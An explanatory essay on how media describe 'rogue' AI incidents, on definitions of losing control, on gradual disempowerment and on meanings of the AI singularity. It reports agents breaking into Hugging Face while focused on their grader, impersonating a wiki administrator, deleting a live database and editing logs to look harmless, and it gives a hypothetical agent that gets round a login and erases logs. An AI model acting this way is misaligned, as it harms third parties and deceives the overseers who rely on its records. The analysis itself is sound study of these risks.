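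*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* makes the same argument by comparing chatbots to cars. When brakes fail, no newspaper prints the headline "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash". Investigators look at the manufacturer's engineering and testing. But when a chatbot produces an apology, coverage may focus on the apology and neglect the company. Readers who see the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked", for example, learn almost nothing about why a company's product could delete a live database.

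Even so, calling something rogue doesn't necessarily excuse the people in charge of it. When a "rogue trader" loses a bank's money, people usually ask why the bank failed to notice. After an agent erased PocketOS's data in April, the public argument was mostly about which humans to blame. Many of the summer's headlines used "rogue" and also named OpenAI or Meta. Companies can also play Crawford's shell game without the word, as Meta and its supplier Irregular did when they blamed each other in dry technical language.

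The critics' argument about detail is stronger. A headline that says only "rogue" can name the company but leave out which decision it got wrong. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that more operational language can support stronger accountability and better decisions about buying and using AI. A statement such as "the testers left the internet connection on" identifies a specific mistake that a regulator can check and an engineer can fix.

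### Whether it repeats the companies' own language

In her column for Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli says she thinks journalists help mislead the public when they borrow AI companies' human-like language, because it hides the flaws and limits that people have built into the systems. Her example is a young relative who connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, knowing from an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Navaroli asks whether this "agent" had escaped containment or attained superintelligence, and answers that it was a motivated child who was good at recognizing patterns.

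The comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion. Navaroli explains the child's behaviour by motivation, and AP tells journalists not to explain AI behaviour that way. The comparison also includes nothing equivalent to a break-in or falsified records.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that developers play up the autonomy and abilities of their systems to support their revenue, and that writers may repeat this without noticing. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, argues that the industry habitually treats whatever a model does as intentional. One of Salvaggio's examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who reportedly gave up a stake in the company over fears of an AI catastrophe. Coxon described the attack on Hugging Face as part of a "general strategy" to "understand" how the models would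 be graded.

Coxon's account describes the agents' behaviour well, since nearly all the agents that the outside investigators sampled had mentioned the grader. The description is accurate whether or not the agents "understood" anything.

Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests covers the human decisions behind the attack more fully, pointing to the reduced safeguards, the impossible tasks and the opening to the internet. Nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face, but a company that trains a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them. "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash,'" Salvaggio writes. "Off leash" better describes what OpenAI did, though both terms are animal metaphors.

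Companies are less clearly the source of the word "rogue" than of "reasoning" or "thinking". Security vendors such as Netwrix and Trend Micro use "rogue AI" to sell protection. But AI developers often preferred mechanical explanations when their own models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic at first mostly blamed its test set-up, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. These explanations may also protect a company's reputation, because a faulty setting sounds easier to fix than a model that keeps attacking despite having evidence that the target is real.

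### What a mechanical description can leave out

Some people who dislike the word "rogue" are still alarmed by the incidents. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good clickbait and obscures important issues, but most of the article explains why researchers are increasingly worried. Salvaggio also thinks the agents' actions are worth worrying about, though less frightening than talk of a "hivemind" suggests.

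One of Moody's cases shows why the choice of words is difficult. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, some of them began editing from an account they had created, whose username matched an administrator's except that a Cyrillic "е" replaced the identical-looking Latin letter. Nobody knows why they did this.

"The system generated a username containing a Cyrillic character" is true and doesn't attribute a mind to the system, but it omits the most important fact, which is that a person would mistake the account for the administrator's. "The agents impersonated an administrator" includes that fact. "Impersonated" is a human word, but the evidence for it is visible, and it need not imply that the agents felt anything. Similarly, the AISI agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A description that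 listed the edits but left out the challenge would hide that the agent adapted.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who studies how people use technology, recommend describing a system by what people build or use it to do, assigning agency to people rather than systems, and avoiding grand metaphors about thought. These rules work well for most software. But "OpenAI used an AI model to break into Hugging Face" assigns all the agency to people and is badly misleading, because it makes the break-in sound like a deliberate crime. When nobody chose the harmful action, a writer needs a way to say that the system produced it.

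Their earlier op-ed for Tech Policy Press quotes a better test from an old warning about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names programmers give to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a piece of code "understand" may mislead many people, including the programmer. The test is to give the code a meaningless name, such as "G0034", and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

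A journalist could describe what an AI system did so that readers can judge whether "rogue" fits. Few readers would call an agent rogue for sending a client's file to the wrong address, but many would if it got round a block, invented a colleague and altered its records. A March commentary in Fortune (2026), by somebody who had warned of these dangers for over a decade, says that AI systems are "literally going rogue" and immediately lists disobeying instructions and resisting shutdown. Readers can check whether AI systems have done these things, whatever they think of the word.

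### An experiment on human-like wording

Most of this argument assumes that wording changes what readers believe. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. People talk about AI as if it knows and wants things even when they know it has no inner life. Macrine hypothesises that, throughout human evolution, only living creatures with bodies could communicate fluently and respond to what others did, so the brain treats fluency and responsiveness as evidence of an agent. If that is right, the system's behaviour matters more than what users have been told about it. Macrine therefore recommends changing how AI products present themselves instead of educating users.

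Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording directly. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States whose main language was English. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 responses.

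They randomly assigned participants to one of five packets. Two were about large language models and two about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For each technology, the researchers edited neutral explanatory articles into one version with human-like language and one without. For example, a passage on language models said that nobody fully understood "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The fifth packet, which they called Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts from articles warning of catastrophic risks.

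| Packet | Responses analysed |
|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 |
| Doomsday | 97 |

Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms. They rated statements about humans losing control of AI, such as that people might become unable to turn off advanced systems. They also judged whether AI would match or replace human workers, how far safety testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Before and after the reading, they described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot so that the researchers could count human-like expressions in their writing.

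Hou and colleagues analysed the answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of little or no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the results on 12 of the 13 measures favoured little or no effect of human-like wording. The result on the other measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. Participants who read about systems that "think" were not noticeably more willing to blame the AI or excuse its developer. This is evidence against the simplest version of Ahmed's worry, that a human-like description quickly shifts blame from the company to the machine.

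The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly supported an effect on one, and was inconclusive on five. The inconclusive measures included loss of control and the AI's own responsibility, the two most relevant to "rogue".

Readers of the Doomsday packet did come to see AI's effect on society as much less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (about 37). Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They note that an earlier experiment, which Inie and Bender helped run, also found that human-like language did not affect trust in AI systems overall.

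But those were the only two measures that the warning clearly changed. For loss of control, the result was inconclusive even for pages about catastrophe, perhaps because only 97 people read them or because the questions before and after were different. So the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect any change in that belief. The Doomsday articles also differed from the others in subject, tone and wording, so we can't tell which of these had the effect.

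Hou and colleagues limit what they conclude from one reading session. Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, but people may see human-like descriptions of AI every day for years. A small change in each reader could also matter across a whole population. Users of the Prolific research platform are not typical of Americans in age or education, and the results may not apply to people in other countries.

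The experiment didn't test the word "rogue" either. Unlike "the model thinks", a passing phrase in an explanatory article, "rogue AI" is an accusation that an AI did something it should not have done on a particular occasion. A direct test would give people the same report of the attack on Hugging Face, with "went rogue" in one version and "broke into another company's servers" in the other, and ask who was responsible and what should happen next. Until someone runs such a test, confident claims that the word misleads the public or is harmless go beyond the evidence.

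### What AI experts believe about tools and agents

Experts also disagree about whether AI could go rogue. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published research or work experience in AI, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and the other saw advanced AI as more like an agent that may develop drives towards self-preservation and control. "Rogue" makes sense in the second view but sounds like a mistake in the first, because a tool can't disobey.

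Experts who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to hold the tool view. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among experts familiar with it, 29 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41 percent of the others. Another is scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Among experts familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

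Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but the survey shows only a correlation. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may have led to their knowledge. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. When Field gave participants short texts about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed.

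Another objection is that the word "rogue" may describe an AI accurately and still direct attention to the wrong danger. One expert, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, wrote that people think it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a software company called Larkfield builds an AI agent that looks for security flaws. During a test, an engineer leaves it connected to the internet. The agent tries to get into a charity's database, fails at the login page, and gets in through a forgotten staff account instead. It copies the list of donors and deletes the logs of its visit. Larkfield's staff could have switched it off at any time, but they didn't look at the alerts for nine hours. A newspaper prints this headline:

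> Rogue AI escapes lab and raids charity's donor list

Readers learn that something alarming happened, but not who made the AI or whether it is still running. An editor who wanted to avoid all human-like language might replace it with "Configuration error at Larkfield exposes charity's donor list". This names the company but turns a break-in into a leak, and leaves out the second attempt and the deleted logs. A better version would be:

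> Larkfield's AI agent broke into charity's donor list and deleted the logs; staff took nine hours to stop it

This version is about twice as long, and Bender and Inie admit that rewording often adds length. But readers learn from it who built the agent, what it did and who could have stopped it sooner, and they can decide for themselves whether "rogue" is the right word.

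## Losing control without any rogue system

In the Larkfield story, an agent did something nobody wanted, and staff stopped it. People can also lose control while every machine does what its owner told it to do. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers each used an ordinary pricing program that reacted to the other's price for the same book. Both programs followed their instructions, but together they raised the price to more than $23 million, which left neither seller much hope of selling the book.

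Popular talk of "rogue AI" and much of the technical writing leave out cases like this, although the International AI Safety Report includes a passive form of loss of control. Chin and colleagues, who cite the booksellers, think writers omit these cases because most discuss losing control without first defining control.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues argue that control over things, including AI systems, matters because it helps people get what they want. They use the example of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry even after a great harvest. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Success by luck doesn't count either, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the outcome.

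A person, a company, a government or a looser group such as the world's mathematicians may set the goals and pursue them through a "system", which can include employees, laws and lorries as well as computers. In the paper's notation, a function f(g, s) gives "yes" if a goal g is plausible and a system s can reliably achieve it. A city is in control of feeding its residents if f gives "yes" for that goal with at least one system available to the city. The city may still get a "no" for another goal, such as reducing traffic.

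Control has four requirements, and each can fail:

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** People must be able to choose goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't set any. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss a flight and lose the whole holiday, when another route or a later flight would have saved it.
2. **A working control loop.** Someone or something has to sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then check the result. Sensing fails if a bus company counts only the passengers who use its app, and then cuts routes that elderly people need. Deciding fails if a driver sees ice and doesn't slow down. Acting fails if a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but the patient gets it too late.
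3. **Enough capacity.** The technical term is "requisite variety", which means having a suitable response to whatever disturbances are likely to come up. A weak heater lacks it in a blizzard. So does a powerful heater whose owner never lets it run at full power. Timing matters as well. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, and had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside them.
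4. **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of a system can have different goals as long as they don't undermine each other or the main goal. If one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output, both serve the company's aims but the main result is turnover.

The requirements overlap, so one failure can often be described in two ways. The rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 could not seal properly in the cold, which was a lack of capacity. But NASA launched on a cold morning partly because it was under pressure to launch often, and that goal conflicted with launching safely.

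AI can help with all four requirements. A navigation app, for example, lets a driver change plans as soon as a road closes. But AI can reduce people's own capacity. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people solved 57 percent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 percent. AI can also add to the disturbances people have to deal with. Fake evidence is now cheap to produce, but courts still have to spend time and money checking it. In both cases, people lose control without the AI gaining it.

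### A city that hands over its food distribution

Suppose a city of 600,000 people hands its food distribution to four AI systems. One forecasts demand, one orders from farms and wholesalers, one plans the lorry routes and one manages stock in the shops. For three years the systems follow their instructions, food gets cheaper, and the city wastes less of it. The council's overall goal is that everyone can get enough affordable food, including in an emergency.

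In the fourth year, after floods elsewhere in the country, the council wants to keep two weeks of food in reserve. The AI systems would accept the new instruction, but the city sold its warehouses when daily deliveries made them unnecessary, and its ten-year contract pays the supplier to keep stocks low. The council can't afford to buy new warehouses and break the contract, so it drops the idea. It can still vote as it likes, but it has lost much of its ability to reset this goal.

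The control loop fails because the forecasting system estimates demand from card payments and online orders, so it can't detect demand from people who pay cash. When a street market closes, 4,000 people who used to pay cash there start looking for food in nearby shops. The system has no record of them, so it doesn't send those shops anything extra. The calculations are correct and the lorries arrive on time. The council doesn't notice the shortage either, because the reports it reads are based on the same data.

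Then a storm closes the main bridge for nine days, and the routing system can't cope with such a long closure. The city used to employ 60 buyers and dispatchers, who would have telephoned farmers on the near side of the river and sent lorries to them. Only three are left, and they have spent years approving the AI's orders. Neighbouring cities can't help because they use the same system and have the same trouble. The area has enough food and lorries, but the city can no longer bring them together in time.

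The sub-goals conflict even in good weather. The council told the ordering system to keep prices down, the routing system to save fuel, and the stock system to reduce waste. The poorest district is at the end of a long route, and its small shops used to throw away a lot of vegetables, so it now gets two deliveries a week instead of six. All three systems meet their targets, but by Thursday people in the district can't buy fresh food, because nobody gave any of the systems the goal of supplying every district.

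Officials could switch off all four systems at any time, but the shops would be empty within days because the city has no other way to stock them. The council therefore still controls the AI but has lost some control over the food supply. A test of whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, would not detect this loss.

Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations in this position give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback for whatever it takes over. The city could have kept one warehouse and enough dispatchers to run a district by hand for a week each year. That would have reduced the savings, so a council under pressure to cut costs might well have decided against it.

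### Gradual disempowerment

A city in this kind of trouble can ask the national government for help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if whole societies came to rely on AI in a similar way.

Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The reasons include voting, consumer choice and the fact that these institutions have always needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a song or an idea spreads only if people pass it on. This gives people some influence even in countries where they can't vote, because they can strike or refuse to cooperate.

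AI could remove this need through many small steps that each seem sensible. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, the government collects more of its tax from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less to lose by ignoring them. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which affects what people ask of their governments. Each change can make the others easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, and that it could happen even if each AI system pursued only the local goals it was given.

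They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of the influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a route to absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. No single agent or event causes this, so there might never be an incident to report.

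One person can lose control in a similar way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a shopkeeper checks an AI's first fifty suggestions about prices and stock, finds them all good, and so stops checking. A test before the product's release may have correctly shown that no single answer could do much harm, but that was true only while the shopkeeper was checking the answers.

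The sociological objection to such scenarios is that hardly anybody in them fights back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people forming movements, demanding laws and changing their minds about technologies. Jedlička borrows a comparison from a history of warfare, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

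This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. However, strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in this scenario people lose that kind of leverage. Resistance would have the best chance early on, when most people could still see more benefit than harm.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Disempowerment" can itself mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

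- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power over somebody isn't always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful.
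- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales writes about takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power, and mostly sets other routes aside. But of incapacitation, disenfranchisement and domination, only domination requires somebody or something to do the dominating. Bales allows that many AI systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, and that they could disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to.

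In the city, people who can't buy fresh food have suffered a mild incapacitation. It would be disenfranchisement if national governments became as dependent as the council, so that nobody could change the direction of policy. The AI systems don't dominate anyone. The company that supplies them might dominate the city if it used the city's dependence to dictate terms, but then the people who run the company would hold the power.

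The distinction also explains why people disagree about how bad gradual disempowerment would be. Some people might not mind relative disempowerment, which could leave them disenfranchised but comfortable, but hardly anyone would accept absolute disempowerment, which would incapacitate them.

### Is the definition too wide?

Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control, as they define them, "have existed for a long time" and do not require superintelligence. Their examples include people missing trains, companies damaging goods and governments losing elections. If all of these are losses of control, critics can reasonably ask whether the term still describes an emergency and how it relates to AI.

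A claim about loss of control has to specify who has lost it and at what level of their goals. A person who misses a train loses control of a minor goal, but can usually take the next train and still achieve the larger one. When the iceberg ruptured five of the Titanic's compartments, one more than the ship could survive flooding, the captain lost control of the ship and then lost his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late but still reached America, their main goal. These levels rank people's goals, whereas Apollo Research's degrees of severity rank the cost of the damage.

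On this view, a loss of control is an emergency when it spreads to goals that people can't do without and they have no way to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar but stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary interruption of control is enough. The city would fall far short of this test, since it could buy warehouses and train dispatchers again within a few years. The four requirements are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses early, while the stricter test is more useful for deciding what to call a catastrophe.

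Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines replaced people in some tasks but left them needed in others, whereas AI might replace human thinking in almost all tasks. Whether this happens depends on how far AI develops and how widely people adopt it.

Another difference is that the supply of AI models is already concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies had 88 percent of the market for supplying language models to businesses in late 2025. Separate human decision-makers tend to make different mistakes, but thousands of organisations that rely on a few similar models may all make the same mistake at once. Other technologies have also spread errors widely, so the difference is one of degree, though it could be large.

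Another weakness of the definition is that it leaves the choice of goals almost entirely open. A population that no longer expected any say in government and wanted only cheap food and entertainment would seem to be in control by this definition, if it reliably got both. Chin and colleagues could reply that alignment has failed when people's small goals no longer serve their larger ones. But if the larger goals had shrunk as well, the two would not conflict. Bales's "disenfranchisement" handles this case better, because it depends on how much influence people have, regardless of what they have come to want.

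### Did humanity ever have control?

Edward Lee, an engineer, thinks the fear of losing control rests on a mistake. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have," he writes in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021). He asks who "we" are, since he finds it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. He also doubts that anyone can steer technology, because each attempt to do so changes the paths it can take next.

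Lee compares software with the fishing boats of Brittany. A French philosopher observed that boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee adds that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, there would be little assurance against bad outcomes. He doesn't think people should give up, because they can still nudge technology in a different direction through incentives, penalties and better public education.

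Part of this disagreement is about the word "control". Under Chin and colleagues' definition, nudging a supertanker counts as control if it reliably gets the ship where people want it to go. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep. Large groups have also controlled some important things. When scientists found that industrial gases called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has been gradually recovering.

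Lee's objection is stronger against the idea that humanity once chose the overall course of technology, which it probably never did. But people can still lose a particular ability. When the city in the example handed over its food distribution, it lost the ability to feed people while the bridge was closed.

Lee's own account also gives a reason to worry about gradual disempowerment. Teenagers could influence Facebook because the company needed them to use it. If AI made companies and governments less dependent on people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people would find it harder even to nudge them.

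## What "AI singularity" means, and how it relates to loss of control

People usually imagine the "AI singularity" as a moment when AI overtakes human intelligence or starts to change the world too fast for anyone to predict. Many also assume that humans would lose control of AI at that moment. Only some definitions of the singularity include loss of control, so two people can agree that a singularity is coming and still expect very different things. Humans could also lose control through gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and would have no obvious starting point.

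The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. For example, 1 divided by x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Most people who talk about an AI singularity don't mean that anything will become infinite.

### What pollsters, futurists and chief executives mean

In its simplest meaning, the AI singularity is a threshold. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) defined it as the moment when artificial general intelligence overtakes the human kind, and asked 2,203 American adults how much they had heard about it. Twelve percent had heard a lot, 29 percent had heard some, and 59 percent had heard little or nothing. Many respondents therefore had little more than that definition to go on when they answered the later questions. Morning Consult reported that roughly three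 in five adults were concerned that AI might reach this point. The definition doesn't require AI to improve itself or people to lose control of it, so we can't tell what these adults were concerned about.

A poll by the science news site Live Science used a more alarming meaning. Its article on the results, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes "a superintelligent entity that can recursively self-improve and escape human control". "Recursively" means that each improved version makes the next one. Of the 1,787 readers who had answered by the time of the article, 46 percent wanted to stop AI development now, 30 percent wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist, and only 9 percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. The respondents were volunteers, not a sample of the public, and the poll's title, *Do you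 think we should stop the progress of AI before it becomes a threat to our species?*, invites a worried answer.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book predicts human-level AI around 2029, followed by accelerating progress until humans and computers essentially merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) treats this merger as Kurzweil's definition of the singularity. It is hard to say what "losing control of AI" would mean after a merger, because people and AI would no longer be separate.

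Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses "singularity" for a change that he says has already begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He says researchers already use AI to do AI research faster. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because it falls well short of an AI system updating its own code without help. He expects people to get used to each new AI ability, and to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. In July 2026, he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

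An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing, which fits Altman's picture of a great change that feels ordinary to the people living through it. But he also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a good description of exponential growth, such as compound interest, which has no singularity. An exponential curve looks the same from every point, so there is no reason to single out any date on it.

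Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has said several times in 2026 that the singularity has begun. In January he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). At the end of that month, many AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a social network made for them, and Musk wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma points out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts. In July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the attack on Hugging Face.

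Musk's statements are weak evidence that anything in particular has happened, because the signs he cites have so little in common. His record of predictions is another reason for doubt. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, none of the chief executives who use the word "singularity" has defined it.

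### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The technical idea is older than any of these uses. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

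Good's sentence about the last invention ends with a condition that some later writers leave out when they quote it: the machine must be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. He therefore treated the intelligence explosion and the loss of control as separate matters from the beginning. He also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual name, though he was not quite the first to use the word this way. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essential event, and a limit on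 prediction as its main consequence. Vinge calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had noticed that science fiction writers who carefully tried to imagine the near future kept reaching a point they could not describe.

Vinge saw AI as only one possible route to the singularity. He also suggested that large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

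A limit on prediction is different from very fast growth. Few people in 1900 could have described the internet, although it took most of a century to arrive. People can also predict some things about a system much more intelligent than they are. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

The philosopher David Chalmers took the step-by-step explosion as the core meaning of the word and asked whether the argument for it holds. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

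1. People will create AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, meaning within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will also follow within decades.

It follows that superintelligence will eventually exist. Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters". They include nuclear war, a lack of interest, and a decision to prevent the research.

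Chalmers defends the first premise much as Bengio does, by arguing that the brain is a machine. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people who plan ahead should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. They can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, but some methods are harder to improve. Human reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

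The third premise is the hardest to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because the returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent improvement leads to a 5 percent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains kept halving, self-improvement would continue forever but add only about 21 percent in total, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

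Another objection is that intelligence is not a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as skill at programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

The table compares these meanings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as two names for one idea, but this fits only some of the meanings in the table.

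| Meaning | What has to happen | Must AI help to improve AI? | Is losing control part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | AGI exceeds human intelligence | No | No |
| Live Science | A superintelligence emerges | Yes | Yes, it can escape control |
| Kurzweil, as Ma describes him | Human and artificial intelligence merge | No | No |
| Altman | Progress speeds up, bit by bit | Yes, in an early form | No |
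| Good and Chalmers | Each generation of machines designs a better one | Yes | No |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | No, though he expects it | No, though he expects it |

### The mathematics of runaway growth

Chalmers's proportionality thesis can be turned into an equation. Let I stand for the ability of the best AI system, and suppose that it grows at the rate

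dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the speed at which ability increases. The constant k sets the general pace, and p measures how strongly today's ability feeds back into further growth. The percentage growth rate is k × I^(p − 1), which explains why p = 1 is the dividing line:

- If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. Ability keeps growing, but less and less impressively for its size.
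- If p is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the percentage itself rises as ability rises, and ability becomes infinite at a definite date.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so growth begins at 50 percent a year in every case. After t years, ability is (1 + 0.25t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.5t) for p = 1, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5t) for p = 2.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
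|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

When p is 2, the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years, which is how a quantity can become infinite in that time. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that works the same way. In his example, AI systems take two years to double the speed of their own processors, the faster systems take one year to double it again, and after four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

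No real system can do this, and the equation gives absurd answers after the critical date. For p = 2, it gives an ability of −2 at three years. The equation presumably stops describing AI before the two years are up, when the systems run short of electricity, chips, useful experiments or something else it leaves out.

Growth without a singularity can also be enormous. With p at 0.9 and the same starting point, ability never becomes infinite, but after 20 years it is 1,024 times its starting level. With p at 1.1, it becomes infinite after 20 years. People living through the first few years would struggle to tell the two cases apart. Chalmers similarly argues that the laws of nature probably rule out an infinite intelligence, but that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit they set.

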